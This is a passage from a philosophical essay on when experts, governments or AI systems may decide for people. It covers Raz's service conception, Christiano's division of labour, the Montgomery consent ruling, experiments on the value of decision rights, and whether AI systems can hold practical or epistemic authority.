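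Hershovitz thinks this makes the thesis empty, since it could absorb any rival theory that turned out to be true. He adds that the thesis is supposed to apply to a particular matter. To find out whether someone has authority over the use of prescription drugs, we ask whether her directives lead to better decisions about drugs, not whether following them is the proper way to decide. Raz treated the choice of a career or friends as an exception to the thesis. If he had accepted the broader reading, he could have said that a government's directives never help people choose their friends, because people have reason to make that choice themselves.

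A service theorist can reply that the thesis isn't empty, because even on the broader reading, nobody has authority unless obeying them helps people act on reasons they already have. This excludes a king who appeals only to his birth. But the broader thesis is much less informative. We can't use it to decide who should choose the memorial until we know how strong the residents' reason to choose together is, and we can't learn that by knowing more about sculpture.

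Cyr also objects that some reasons, such as a soldier's reason to attack a hill, exist only because people already stand in a relation to an authority. He thinks the service conception can hardly justify an authority by the help it gives with problems the authority itself created. This objection doesn't fit the memorial well, because the residents were neighbours, and had lost people, before any council took up the question. It seems more serious for a state that asks its citizens to die for it.

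Raz and Hershovitz may differ mainly in degree. Raz writes that because participation is valuable in itself, it may justify accepting "some shortfall in other dimensions of performance". Hershovitz suspects that he would accept more than Raz would. Raz's caution about democracy is thin evidence for Rondel's conclusion that Raz cares only about results, because someone can value participation for its own sake and still think that many elected governments lack authority.

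### Citizens choose the aims, experts choose the means

Even people who think a town should govern itself don't want to vote on the composition of concrete. The philosopher Thomas Christiano proposes a division of labour in which citizens choose their society's aims and leave experts and officials to work out how to achieve them. As Kruger explains, Christiano thinks both procedures and results matter. Political decisions are public, so people with conflicting interests need to see that those interests receive equal consideration, and he thinks only democratic procedures can properly show them this. On his division of labour, citizens can keep their equal standing without each needing technical expertise.

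Suppose the town votes to build a flood wall and asks its engineers to design it. They find that in any year the river has a 1 in 50 chance of topping a three-metre wall and a 1 in 200 chance of topping a four-metre wall. The higher wall costs twice as much and hides the river from the main street. If each year's chance is independent, the lower wall has about a 64 per cent chance of being topped at least once in fifty years, and the higher wall about a 22 per cent chance.

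The engineers can calculate these figures, but their training doesn't tell them which wall to build. That depends on how much money and how much of the view it is worth giving up to reduce the risk. Choosing the wall's height involves deciding how safe the town should be, so it is a choice about ends as well as means.

The residents could try to settle this in advance by stating their aim more exactly. They might vote to accept no more than a 10 per cent chance of a flood in fifty years. To meet that target, the wall would have to hold back every flood smaller than one expected about once in 475 years. The residents can't know whether they want that until somebody tells them the cost. So they need to hear about the means before they can settle their aims, and the engineers may have to consult them more than once.

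A sensible division would therefore have the engineers present several options, with the costs and risks of each, and let the residents choose. Like the surgeon who calls a risky operation "not feasible", the engineers could still make a value judgement by leaving out an option, such as moving the riverside houses uphill. They also have to decide how cautious to be when the flood records are short. Underestimating floods could kill people, while overestimating them would waste money the town could have spent on its school. The engineers should at least say which mistake they tried harder to avoid.

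The memorial decision is harder to divide into aims and means. If the town's aim is to honour the dead, then the uncut stone and the wall of names are both means, and Christiano's proposal seems to leave the choice to the panel. That can't be what he wants, because residents who disagree about the two designs are disagreeing about what honouring the dead involves. It may work better to ask whether residents who agreed on all the facts could still reasonably disagree than to ask whether a decision is about means. They could disagree about the wall of names and the height of the flood wall, but not about whether the foundations will hold.

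### When a government uses AI

The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that good results are not enough to justify the power that people exercise through AI systems. Those in power must also have proper authority, meaning that they are the right people to hold that power. Members of the community must be able to tell whether those in power have this authority, so those in power must explain their decisions, including the part computers played, to the whole community as well as to the people affected.

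Suppose the council uses an AI system to decide which households receive grants for flood repairs. One applicant learns that her house scored 61 and the cut-off was 65. She may find this useful, but the town still doesn't know from it who decided that a ruined kitchen should count for more than a ruined workshop. Residents can vote out the council if it made that decision, but they can't vote out the company that built the system. This would be a problem even if every grant went to the right house. It differs from the opacity of AI advice about someone's personal life, where usually only the user needs to understand the answer.

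German constitutional law offers one way to check for proper authority. Engel (2026) explains in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that an act of government should have both substantive and personal legitimacy. Substantive legitimacy comes from a decision of the legislature, and personal legitimacy comes from the official who acts, whose appointment must trace back through parliament to the voters. Private bodies may sometimes exercise delegated powers, but only with an explicit justification, such as superior expertise. So expertise can be a reason for the people's representatives to delegate a power, but they must still make that decision.

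Engel worries that AI systems may shift power outside this chain. Private companies build the leading language models and give them different moral leanings, which the companies don't disclose. He and his colleagues tested four models on three versions of a dilemma about whether to sacrifice one person to save five. In the first, an observer can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five. In the second, she would have to push someone off a bridge to stop the trolley. In the third, a medical case, saving five patients means losing a sixth who would otherwise have survived.

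Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama were all more willing than human participants to pull the lever. In the other two versions of the trolley problem, Claude was very hesitant to sacrifice anyone, while the other three models mostly chose to save the five. The researchers then told the models which moral approach to follow. Gemini was quite responsive and Mistral somewhat so, Llama hardly changed its answers, and Claude resisted deciding on utilitarian grounds. These results date from 2025, and newer models may respond differently. But if a town asked a model to rank its flood rescue plans, the ranking could depend on which company's product it had bought, and nobody in the town would have chosen the moral view behind it. Engel suggests governments can test models for such leanings, though they shouldn't expect any model to be neutral.

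In his 2019 slides *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, Cyr applies his earlier distinction to automated decisions. He argues that for certain decisions, being right matters less than whether the decision is our own, was made by a responsible moral agent, or came from deliberation that took the meaning of the issues seriously. The decision-maker may therefore have to be part of the community, a moral agent, or someone to whom things can have meaning, depending on the case.

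These requirements are separate. A judge from another country is a moral agent but not a member of the town. She might be acceptable in a trial for theft, where the defendant needs someone who can take responsibility for convicting him, but not as the person who chooses the memorial. An AI system that had learned everything in the town's archives would know more about the flood than most residents do, but that knowledge wouldn't make it a member of the town. Timing traffic lights seems to involve none of Cyr's requirements, so his argument gives no reason to keep a machine from doing it.

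Cyr repeats that no issue is functional or existential by nature. His example is "Robertson vs. Philips", presumably the two kinds of screw. Robertson screws are a Canadian invention, and some Canadians are attached to them. Since people can be attached even to a kind of screw, attachment alone can't show that a decision should be reserved for them.

Functional decisions aren't always safe to automate either. Cyr warns that a system may be trained to optimise the wrong thing or rely on incomplete data. For example, government records may cover people who use public assistance but miss people who pay for similar help through private insurance. A system trained on those records could treat the first group as riskier only because the records contain more about them.

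Governments can also use AI systems without letting them decide anything. In 2025, the Scottish Government was the first to use Consult, a tool built by the UK government, on a live public consultation. The consultation asked how to regulate non-surgical cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, and received more than 2,000 responses. Consult generated a list of themes, officials checked and refined it, and the tool then sorted the responses into those themes. Because this was a first trial, officials also read every response themselves. Officials considered the policy, and ministers and the Scottish Parliament kept the final decision.

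Sorting responses isn't entirely neutral, though this arrangement seems easy to defend. If a woman writes about her sister's injury and the tool files her response under "training costs", a minister who sees only the totals will miss her point. Officials who read every response can catch that. If officials stop reading to save time, elected ministers will still make the decision, but they will know what the public said only through categories that nobody has checked against the responses.

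### Whether people value a say for its own sake

If an AI system or a panel would choose well, would people still want a say? Engel discusses this using two terms from political science. A government has input legitimacy if its power comes from the people and they can take part, and output legitimacy if it solves their problems. "Legitimacy" here means what people accept, which is closer to Weber's sense than to the philosophers'. Engel reports a laboratory experiment, which he published in 2024 with Luigi Mittone and Azzurra Morreale, that compared input and output legitimacy.

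Participants earned a fixed income by doing a tedious task and were supposed to pay 30 per cent of it in tax. The tax went to organisations from a list of ten, which the researchers had chosen so that most of the student participants would probably support some but not all of them. By default, a random draw picked the recipient. Participants could pay a small part of their earnings to switch to a system that gave them some influence. In one system, the organisation with the most support received all the money. In another, the three most popular shared it. In the third, each organisation's share grew with its votes.

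The more influence a system gave participants, the more they were willing to pay for it, and the more honestly they paid their taxes. The researchers also asked participants which organisations they expected to be popular, and most correctly expected to find other people's choices acceptable. Engel and his colleagues concluded that participants wanted influence mainly to send the money where they wanted it to go, rather than for its own sake.

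Suppose a student approves of four of the ten organisations. The random draw gives her a 40 per cent chance of a recipient she likes. If she thinks the most popular organisation has an 80 per cent chance of being one of her four, she would expect majority choice to double her chances. She could reasonably pay to switch even if she didn't care about voting.

The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that people want a say regardless of what it gets them. But it also doesn't show that they don't care about having one. The alternative to voting was a lottery, so nobody had to choose between having a say and leaving the decision to someone with better judgement. And choosing a charity for a small tax payment probably wouldn't make a group of students feel like a "We".

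A better test would be whether people will give up a result they want so that the town can decide. Suppose a resident prefers the uncut stone, knows that the panel agrees with her and expects the town to vote for the wall of names. If she still wants the town to vote, she must value something other than getting the memorial she prefers. That might only be avoiding a quarrel with her neighbours, so she would have to make her choice in private.

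## How deciding for oneself is weighed against getting it right

A resident who wants the town to vote on a memorial, even though she expects to lose, is willing to give up the memorial she likes so that the town can decide. Individuals face the same tradeoff whenever an expert would choose better than they would. Whether they should accept a worse choice to make it themselves depends on why deciding for oneself is valuable.

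### What choosing is good for

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in *The Significance of Choice* (1988), distinguished three kinds of value in choosing. Choosing has instrumental value when it is a good way to get what one wants, as when a diner picks a dish she will enjoy. It has demonstrative value when the result is meant to express something about the person who chose. Scanlon wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, even though she would pick something she liked better, because his choice reflects his thoughts about her and the occasion. Choosing has symbolic value when adults normally make the choice for themselves, so that taking it away from someone marks her as less than a competent adult.

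Only the instrumental value of deciding for oneself shrinks as the expert improves. A man who proposes to a woman tells her that he chose her, and he can't honestly say that if a matchmaker chose her, however good the matchmaker is.

The symbolic value of choosing for oneself depends on custom. Where parents arrange everyone's marriage, a daughter whose parents choose her husband isn't being singled out as incompetent, so she has less reason to complain on that ground than she would if all her friends chose for themselves, though she may have other complaints.

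Mill thought that making choices also makes people better at choosing. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* quotes his claim that faculties such as perception and judgement "are exercised only in making a choice", and treats this as more central to *On Liberty* than his claim that people know their own circumstances best.

Suppose a woman makes one large financial decision a year. An adviser would get 90% of them right. She starts at 60%, and each decision she makes raises her chance of getting the next one right by two percentage points. After fifteen decisions she is as good as the adviser, and on average she has made 2.4 more mistakes than he would have. That could be worthwhile at twenty-five, though probably not at seventy, and not at any age if a single mistake would ruin her. *Choosing Not to Choose* weighs the effort of deciding and the harm from errors against what people learn by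 deciding, including what they come to want. Practice is a weak reason for leaving decisions about marriage to the couple, since few people marry often enough to improve at them.

### Moral understanding and deference

Some decisions depend on moral questions, and the philosopher Alison Hills thinks that deferring to others on these questions leaves something out even when it produces the right answer. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), she describes Eleanor, who has begun to wonder whether it is wrong to eat meat. Eleanor asks a reliable friend instead of thinking it through, and believes him when he tells her that it is wrong.

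Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But she doesn't understand why, which for Hills means that she can't explain the verdict in her own words or work out what to think about a similar case, such as leather shoes. If she gives up meat, she isn't acting on the considerations that make eating it wrong. Hills opposes simply taking somebody's word on a moral question, but she doesn't object to asking for advice as long as one then thinks about it.

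David Enoch, in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), focuses instead on the people a moral mistake would harm. A citizen deciding whether to support a war may know that a friend judges such questions better than she does. If she follows her own judgement anyway, she gains a moral achievement of her own but raises the chance that she will help do something terrible to other people. Enoch thinks the achievement is a poor reason to expose them to the extra risk. He can agree with Hills that it would be better still if the citizen saw the answer for herself.

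Enoch's argument is convincing when other people would bear the harm of a mistake. It applies much less to a marriage, where most of the risk falls on the two people choosing. Deciding for oneself therefore counts for less the larger the share of the risk that falls on others.

People can also defer to someone else's judgement and come to understand it later. A daughter who must decide tonight whether doctors should go on treating her unconscious father can follow a wiser friend's judgement, then spend the next month working out why it was right. Enoch's argument does not imply that the friend has a right to command her.

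### Two readings of the independence condition

Raz's independence condition asks whether it is better to conform to reason than to decide for oneself. That sounds like an instruction to weigh one thing against the other. On this weighing reading, an expert may direct someone only if

(expert's accuracy − own accuracy) × stakes > value of deciding

where the stakes are how much better a right decision is than a wrong one, and the value of deciding is in the same units. The formula is a reconstruction. Raz never wrote one, and his remarks on comparing values suggest that he would have distrusted the numbers.

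Suppose a couple would be right about their marriage 60 per cent of the time, a right decision is worth 100 more than a wrong one, and choosing for themselves is worth 35. A matchmaker who is right 90 per cent of the time offers a gain of 0.30 × 100, or 30. That is less than 35, so she may not direct them. If better data raise her accuracy to 98 per cent, the gain is 38, and she may direct them, as she may at any accuracy above 95 per cent. The couple then lose the decision because her accuracy has improved, although nothing about them or about marriage has changed.

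On the domain reading, the better data make no difference, because the condition depends only on whether the matter is one that belongs to the person, whatever the expert could add. Joel Feinberg defended a similar view in *Harm to Self* (1986), where he compared a person's control over her own life to a nation's sovereignty over its territory. A country doesn't lose the right to govern itself when a neighbour learns to govern better. For Feinberg, a person's domain includes her body and the decisions that shape her life, such as what career to enter and whom to marry.

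Feinberg's view is close to the domain reading but goes further. He was writing about what the law may force people to do for their own good, and he held that sovereignty covers trivial matters as well as important ones. On his view, a competent adult could refuse the pharmacist's dose on the same grounds as the matchmaker's choice of husband. A Razian who adopts the domain reading would want a smaller domain, limited to choices that matter to the person because she makes them.

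Raz's text better fits the reading that deciding for oneself is weighed against getting it right. Kirby describes autonomy, in Raz's usual sense, as supplying a reason that other reasons can outweigh, and says this is the point of the independence condition. But Tucker reads Raz as limiting jurisdiction, and a limit of that kind usually holds even when someone else is more competent, so the text may not settle the matter.

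The weighing reading has another problem besides its sensitivity to progress. If the value of deciding stays at 35 while the stakes double, the 90 per cent matchmaker's advantage is worth 60, so she may direct the couple. People would therefore lose their most important decisions first, which seems backwards. One repair is to let the value of deciding rise with the stakes. If it is always 35 per cent of them, the stakes cancel out, and an expert may direct people only if she is at least 35 percentage points more accurate than they are. No expert could then direct a couple who are right 70 per cent of the time, because even an infallible matchmaker would be only 30 points more accurate.

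The domain reading is hard to accept when a choice would be disastrous. If the matchmaker knows one partner will kill the other, it seems perverse to say that the size of the gain is irrelevant. Feinberg would first ask whether the choice is voluntary. A woman who doesn't know her fiancé is dangerous hasn't chosen to marry a dangerous man, so others may stop her long enough to tell her. If she understands the danger and still wants to go ahead, Feinberg would let her. Anyone who finds that intolerable has to accept some weighing of her right to decide against the outcome, at least in extreme cases.

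The two readings can also agree in practice. If the couple has a 60 per cent chance of choosing correctly, and getting it right is worth 100, even a perfect matchmaker can add only 40. Someone who weighs that gain against the value of choosing one's own spouse, and puts that value at 45, will side with the couple against any matchmaker.

### Whether the two values can be compared

The weighing reading requires a value such as 35, and Placani doubts that there always is one. Conforming to reason and deciding for oneself may be incommensurable, meaning that neither is worth more than the other and they aren't equal.

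In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz gave a test for incommensurability. If two options are exactly equal in value, a small improvement to one makes it the better option, but this need not happen if they are incommensurable. Suppose a couple cannot say whether a gain of 35 in their prospects is worth giving up the choice. If a gain of 37 leaves them just as torn, then the gain of 35 and the choice were not equal in value.

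Raz saw the difficulty, but replied that it assumes the reasons for deciding independently are unrelated to the reasons for getting the answer right, which he thought was false. They are sometimes related, since people may, for instance, work harder at a marriage they chose. But Placani points out that two values can be related without being comparable, and she quotes Raz's admission that in such cases "whether one is then subject to authority is undetermined".

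In the example, we can replace the 35 with a range, so that choosing is worth between 25 and 45 and there is no fact about where in that range its value lies. A matchmaker who offers 20 clearly may not direct the couple. Offers of 30 and 38 fall within the range. Even an infallible matchmaker offers only 40, which is also within it, so no matchmaker is clearly permitted to direct the couple.

If the balance of reasons doesn't establish the matchmaker's claim, the couple have no duty to obey her and can go on as before. So the objection damages the weighing reading as a method of calculation, but it also brings that reading's results for decisions like marriage closer to those of the domain reading.

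Placani also objects that right reason is too vague to apply. This affects the accuracy figures in the formula, because nobody can be right 98 per cent of the time about questions that lack a right answer. If there is no fact about whether 30 couples in 100 should marry, and the accuracy figures hold for the other 70, the better matchmaker's advantage falls to 0.38 × 70, or about 27 per 100 couples. Even an infallible matchmaker's advantage would be only 28, which is still below 35.

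### Whether the condition counts a reason twice

Another objection is that even if the values can be compared, Raz's theory compares them badly. Presumably, one of the reasons that apply to a woman is that it is good to choose her own husband. If the normal justification thesis already includes that reason, the independence condition counts it again.

The 98 per cent matchmaker offers the couple a gain of 38 but takes away a choice worth 35, a net gain of 3. If the normal justification thesis has already subtracted the 35, she passes it by 3. Subtracting the 35 again would leave her 32 short, and she would wrongly fail because the same loss was counted twice.

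Kirby provides the objection's main premise, that autonomy is an ordinary, first-order reason for action, of the kind the normal justification thesis is about. A defender of Raz can accept this and still deny that the thesis should count autonomy. The thesis measures how well directives help people do what they have reason to do. A directive can help a man take the right dose or, if the matchmaker is good enough, marry the right woman, but it can't help him choose her himself, because obeying a directive can't make the choice his own. So the reason to choose for oneself doesn't belong in a measure of how useful obedience is, and the second condition is the first to count it.

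However, directives can protect a choice. A registrar who makes every couple wait a month before the wedding gives them time to think, and they still decide for themselves what to do when the month ends. The reply applies only to directives that settle a question the person has reason to decide for themselves.

Weighing the two also requires care about what goes into the value of deciding, because putting all the benefits of choosing into one number counts some of them twice, whether or not Raz did this. Scanlon's instrumental value must be left out because the couple's 60 per cent accuracy already includes it. Conly's point that a bad decision can destroy later freedom should be counted in the stakes. That leaves mostly the demonstrative and symbolic value of choosing, and any understanding the person would gain.

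On the domain reading, the objection doesn't arise, since there is no sum in which to count anything.

### Who settles where the boundary lies

Both readings leave open who should decide when a technical choice also affects how a person lives. For example, a violinist takes a heart drug that makes her fingers slightly clumsy. For most patients the dose is a technical matter, but she would accept a somewhat higher risk of a heart attack to keep playing. The pharmacist says pharmacists should set doses, while the violinist says she should decide this one because it affects her life.

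If the pharmacist decides which decisions are personal, she sets the limits of her own power, much as a tribunal with power only over furnished flats could extend its reach by declaring an unfurnished flat furnished. She may also not know relevant facts about her patient, such as that he plays the violin. But if the patient decides, he could call every decision personal, including whether to finish a course of antibiotics.

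On Raz's theory there is a fact about whose decision it is, and either the patient or the pharmacist could be wrong about it. But he also says that one's own judgement directs one to recognise another's authority, which suggests that the patient is the first to decide whose decision it is. There are two other good reasons for this. Knowing more pharmacology wouldn't help anyone judge how much playing the violin matters in this woman's life, so the pharmacist isn't an expert on the question in dispute. The patient's mistakes are also easier to repair. If she wrongly insists that the dose is hers to choose, she can still ask the pharmacist what to take and then take it. If a matchmaker wrongly rules that a marriage is a technical matter, the couple have no similar way to get their choice back.

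That argument is weaker when other people are in danger. A patient who stops her antibiotics early may help breed resistant bacteria, and she can't decide alone that this is nobody else's business. Societies usually hand such disputes to a third party, and the law on medical consent shows how one society set the limit.

### Informed consent after *Montgomery*

Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes. Women with diabetes tend to have large babies, and there was a 9 to 10 per cent chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her consultant didn't tell her about this risk. The consultant thought the chance of serious harm to the baby was very small, and that most women, if told of the risk, would ask for a caesarean, which she didn't think was in their interests. The shoulders did get stuck, and the boy was born in 1999 with severe disabilities.

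Under the British rule from *Sidaway* (1985), a doctor could generally keep quiet about a risk if a responsible body of medical opinion would have done the same, so the medical profession decided what patients needed to know. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Doctors must now take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to think it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. For example, a pharmacist would have reason to warn a violinist that a drug could make her fingers clumsy, but might not have the same reason to warn an accountant.

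The court held that an adult of sound mind is entitled to decide which, if any, of the available treatments to have. It did not ask whether the consultant would have chosen better than her patient. This reasoning is much closer to the domain reading than to weighing. Lady Hale, one of the judges, added that the consultant's preference for an ordinary birth looked like a value judgement as well as a medical one, and that other doctors' opinions were irrelevant to value judgements.

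The court did allow exceptions. Doctors may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency, and they may withhold information that would seriously damage the patient's health. But the court warned doctors not to use the second exception to stop a patient from making a choice they consider bad for her. Patients may decline to hear about the risks, but they may not demand whatever treatment they like, because the right to choose covers only the available options.

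That last limit leaves doctors a good deal of control. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the medical profession decides which alternatives count as reasonable. If there are ten possible treatments and a doctor judges only four of them reasonable, she need not mention the other six, provided that a responsible body of medical opinion would support her. The patient then chooses from the doctor's list. Some such rule is probably unavoidable, since a doctor can't discuss every treatment ever tried. But she may have left out one of the six because she thinks its risks aren't worth taking, and *Montgomery* gave that kind of judgement to patients.

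### What people pay to keep a decision

Economists have tried to measure how much people value making a decision themselves, apart from what it gets them. This is difficult because people usually expect to choose better for themselves than anyone else would, which also gives them a reason to keep control.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, designed a two-part experiment to remove that reason. In the first part, one player, the principal, holds the right to run a risky project and may hand it to another, the agent. Whoever ends up with the right picks one of two projects and chooses how much effort to make. Effort costs points and sets the percentage chance of success. Before learning how much effort the agent has chosen, the principal states the minimum she would require to hand over the decision. If the agent has chosen at least that much, he gets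 the right to decide.

In one of the ten versions of the game, a principal who keeps control and makes an effort of 60 pays 36 points for it. After that payment, she gets 184 points if the project succeeds and 64 if it fails, an average of 136. If she hands over control and the agent runs the project he prefers, she pays nothing and gets 190 points for a success and 100 for a failure. Her average is also 136 if the agent makes an effort of 40. A principal who cared only about her average winnings would therefore delegate to any agent who would make an effort of at least 40. If she requires an effort of 65, she delegates only when doing so would earn her an average of at least 158.5 points, about 16.5 per cent more than keeping control.

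However, she might do that because of her attitude to risk. The second part of the experiment controls for this by turning each principal's choices into pairs of lotteries, one with the payoffs of keeping control and one with the payoffs of delegating at the effort she had demanded. Nobody tells her where the lotteries come from, and neither involves keeping or giving up control. She states the smallest certain sum she would accept in place of each. If she had placed no value on control itself, the two sums should match. Principals valued the delegation lottery 16.7 per cent more on average, which means they had been giving up gains of about that size to keep control.

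Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), in a paper with the same main title, repeated the experiment in Cologne with 60 individual principals and found 17.0 per cent. They also had 30 teams of two make the decisions jointly. The teams averaged 17.6 per cent overall, but the average was 8.6 per cent in the 21 teams whose members were content with how they had worked together and 38.7 per cent in the nine where somebody felt excluded or had given up. Nine teams is a very small sample, and in the journal version Buffat and colleagues (2023) call the further analysis of the teams exploratory.

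Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found the same preference in France and Japan and tested possible reasons for it. In some sessions, they replaced the agent with a computer program, so keeping control no longer freed the principal from another person's decisions. In others, the program decided on behalf of a passive human, so the principal could still enjoy having power over someone. Neither independence from others nor power over them made a significant difference. The remaining explanation was a wish to carry out one's own decision, which they call self-reliance. They note that an earlier experiment with a different design found that independence did matter.

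Freundt, Herz and Kopp used a simpler method in *Choosing (not) to choose*, a study of 1,422 people online. They found two lotteries that each person liked equally, then asked how much that person would pay to pick between them instead of having someone else pick. Picking gained people nothing, since they liked both lotteries equally, but on average they would pay 5.0 per cent of the expected value to do it. While 53.8 per cent would pay to choose, 19.1 per cent would pay nothing either way, and 27.1 per cent would pay to have somebody else choose. The average fell by half in a further version where the alternative was a coin toss instead of a person. This is slightly at odds with the French and Japanese results, in which it made no significant difference whether the other party was human.

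### Why preferences are only indirect evidence

Zurich-style games measure how much people want to decide for themselves, and only over a small lottery. The formula requires a value for how much deciding matters, so replacing its 35 with the 16.7 per cent from these games would be a mistake.

People can want control too much or too little. The Cologne students in quarrelling two-person teams held on to decisions more than four times as tightly as those in contented teams, but it is hard to believe that quarrelling made having a say four times as morally important. Freundt and Herz, in *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, found a preference for choosing in the general population of nine countries. Its strength differed starkly between countries, with tentative signs of a link to how far a society accepts unequal power. If people who grow up under strict hierarchies care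 less about deciding for themselves, deciding may matter less to their lives. It may equally be that hierarchy has weakened their desire to decide, as with the woman who has obeyed her father for so long that she no longer wants to choose.

The principals in these experiments gave up money to keep a decision from agents who weren't experts and were no better at it than they were. None of the decisions risked anything as serious as a bad marriage.

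Still, preferences are some evidence. On Scanlon's account, a choice is valuable partly because of what it expresses, and it can express little for someone who doesn't care who makes it. If almost everyone had been indifferent, a defender of the independence condition would have had to account for that.

The condition can accommodate the 27.1 per cent who would pay not to choose. Like the patient who tells her doctor that she doesn't want to hear the risks, they can hand the decision to someone else without anyone having authority over them. An expert who made the decision before they offered it would need a different justification.

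## Where AI systems differ from human experts

People who would rather not make a decision can now hand it to an AI system as easily as to a doctor or a friend. Handing over one decision doesn't give the system or the doctor a right to make the next one. But a doctor is at least the kind of being that could have authority over someone, and it is less obvious that an AI system is, however good its answers are.

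### Whether a system can issue a directive

In November 2023, a city councilman in Porto Alegre, Brazil, revealed that ChatGPT had written a law the council had adopted. He had given it a 49-word prompt and hadn't told the other council members, because he thought the proposal would never reach a vote if they knew. *The Death of the Legal Author* (Rabanos and Spaić, 2026) uses the case to ask whether something without intentions can make law.

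Rabanos and Spaić begin with Raz's idea that an authority claims to be legitimate, which only some things can do. An authority must be able to communicate its directives, and people must be able to tell what a directive requires without reopening the arguments for and against it. Rabanos and Spaić add that it must be able to issue directives. A chatbot that tells a patient to take forty milligrams seems to meet the first two requirements. The third is harder to meet, because many legal philosophers think that a law or an order expresses somebody's intention, and Rabanos and Spaić argue that language models have no intentions. Their evidence is mostly about models from 2023 and early 2024, and the argument may be harder to make for systems that carry out long plans.

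Rabanos and Spaić conclude that an AI system's output can count as law despite the system's lack of intention, though they leave open whether it should. They discuss a story in which a tribe finds a book of rules and decides at a meeting to live by it. The chief settles disputes by the book, and children learn from it how to behave. Then someone discovers that a thousand cats produced the text by walking on typewriters, while the person looking after them kept whatever made sense. Rabanos and Spaić take the story to suggest that a text becomes law through the use a community makes of it, whoever or whatever wrote it.

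The story supports a weaker conclusion about authority than about law. The rules bind the tribe because the tribe adopted them. Nobody would say that the cats have authority over the chief, and a second volume from them would bind no one until the tribe adopted it too. The Porto Alegre law likewise came into force because the council voted for it. Rabanos and Spaić point out that, in law, the power to make rules always comes from another rule. A legislature could in principle give an AI system this power. The system's orders might then be legally binding, but they could still be illegitimate.

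When a couple ask an AI assistant whether to marry, no rule gives its answer any force. If they ignore the answer, the assistant has no grounds for complaint, which for Darwall would be enough to show that it lacks authority over them. A human matchmaker may have no authority over them either, but they could promise to follow her verdict, and she could feel let down if they didn't. It is doubtful that anyone can be bound by a promise to a chatbot. AI systems therefore seem to differ in kind from human experts in their ability to impose duties, and this gives them less standing to tell anyone what to do.

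### People and instruments

The philosopher Benjamin McMyler contrasts depending on another agent with relying on an instrument. Suppose a patient takes forty milligrams of a drug because her pharmacist told her to. If her sister questions the dose, the patient can send her to the pharmacist, who then has to defend it. If the patient had worked out the dose herself from her weight, using a faulty bathroom scale, she couldn't send her sister to the scale. On McMyler's account, someone who accepts an authority's word shares responsibility for settling the question with that authority, while someone who relies on an ordinary instrument keeps the responsibility. He thinks Raz's notion of preemption doesn't capture this difference, because the scale's reading also replaces the patient's own guess about her weight, even though she doesn't defer to the scale as she does to the pharmacist.

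An AI system has something in common with both a doctor and a scale. It can give reasons for the dose when the sister asks, which a scale can't, but it has no licence to lose and probably can't be sorry. McMyler allows that some instruments have authority derived from their makers, as a road sign may. If a developer vouched for its system's medical advice and accepted the blame for mistakes, the patient could refer her sister's question to the developer. This would also partly meet Adams's condition that whoever gives orders must accept responsibility for them. A developer that tells users to check everything with a doctor has declined that responsibility, which makes its system more like the scale.

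Users can easily overlook how AI systems differ from human experts, because a chatbot talks like a person. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) contrasts clinicians, whom patients rightly trust for their training and experience, with clocks and calculators, which people don't usually treat as authorities. It argues that people defer to AI systems partly because they see them as human-like. It also argues that a technology can still be a legitimate epistemic authority for a task if its abilities and limits are understood well enough.

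### Accuracy without expertise

Even if an AI system can't give orders, it might be an epistemic authority. Some scholars think people may even be obliged to rely on a sufficiently accurate system. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine reject this in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), arguing that genuine expertise involves understanding and certain intellectual abilities, which AI systems lack however accurate their predictions. According to *New Publication*, a summary of the paper by the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, this applies to large language models too, and AI systems can have at most a weak authority in certain contexts. Ferrario and his colleagues think a person who has learned to use a system well can form a "hybrid" with it, which can be both an expert and an authority.

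A source may deserve belief even if it understands nothing, as a tide table does. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, similarly defend the comparison between AI and human experts. They say it was meant to show only that AI could be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that AI is an expert. They also suggest that AI may be a new sort of case, in which something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, finds it very plausible that some AI systems already serve as epistemic authorities, and he counts this against any theory that requires an authority to have beliefs.

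This reply seems right as long as the patient's case resembles those the system has been tested on. Understanding matters more when a case is unusual. A pharmacist who knows why a drug is dangerous for people with weak kidneys can see that it may also be dangerous for a badly dehydrated marathon runner, even if she has never treated one. A system that had only matched doses to outcomes might miss this. But understanding is valuable because it makes an adviser more reliable, so if a system handled unusual cases just as well without it, it is hard to see what a patient would lose by believing the system. The difference in epistemic authority between AI systems and human experts therefore looks like one of degree, and it gets smaller as systems improve, though it doesn't follow that anyone has to obey them.

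### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

If a system is more reliable than its user, how much should the user's own view still count? For human experts, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski gives a strict answer: an authority's belief "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing" the same thing. Popowicz, in *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, explains that Zagzebski adapted Raz's theory of political authority to belief. McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, says the resulting authority over belief genuinely parallels authority over action. Zagzebski doesn't think this threatens anyone's autonomy because, in her view, a person who governs her own beliefs conscientiously will sometimes have to believe on authority.

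Zagzebski's main argument is about accuracy. In an example from Popowicz, an expert is 78 per cent confident of something that a layperson is inclined to doubt. If the layperson averages the expert's confidence with her own, she ends up below 78 per cent, even if she gives the expert most of the weight. But the expert is more likely than she is to have the right level of confidence, so any compromise moves her away from the better estimate. Zagzebski accepts that it is good in some way for beliefs to reflect all of one's own reasons, but she thinks it is better to have more true beliefs when someone can't have both.

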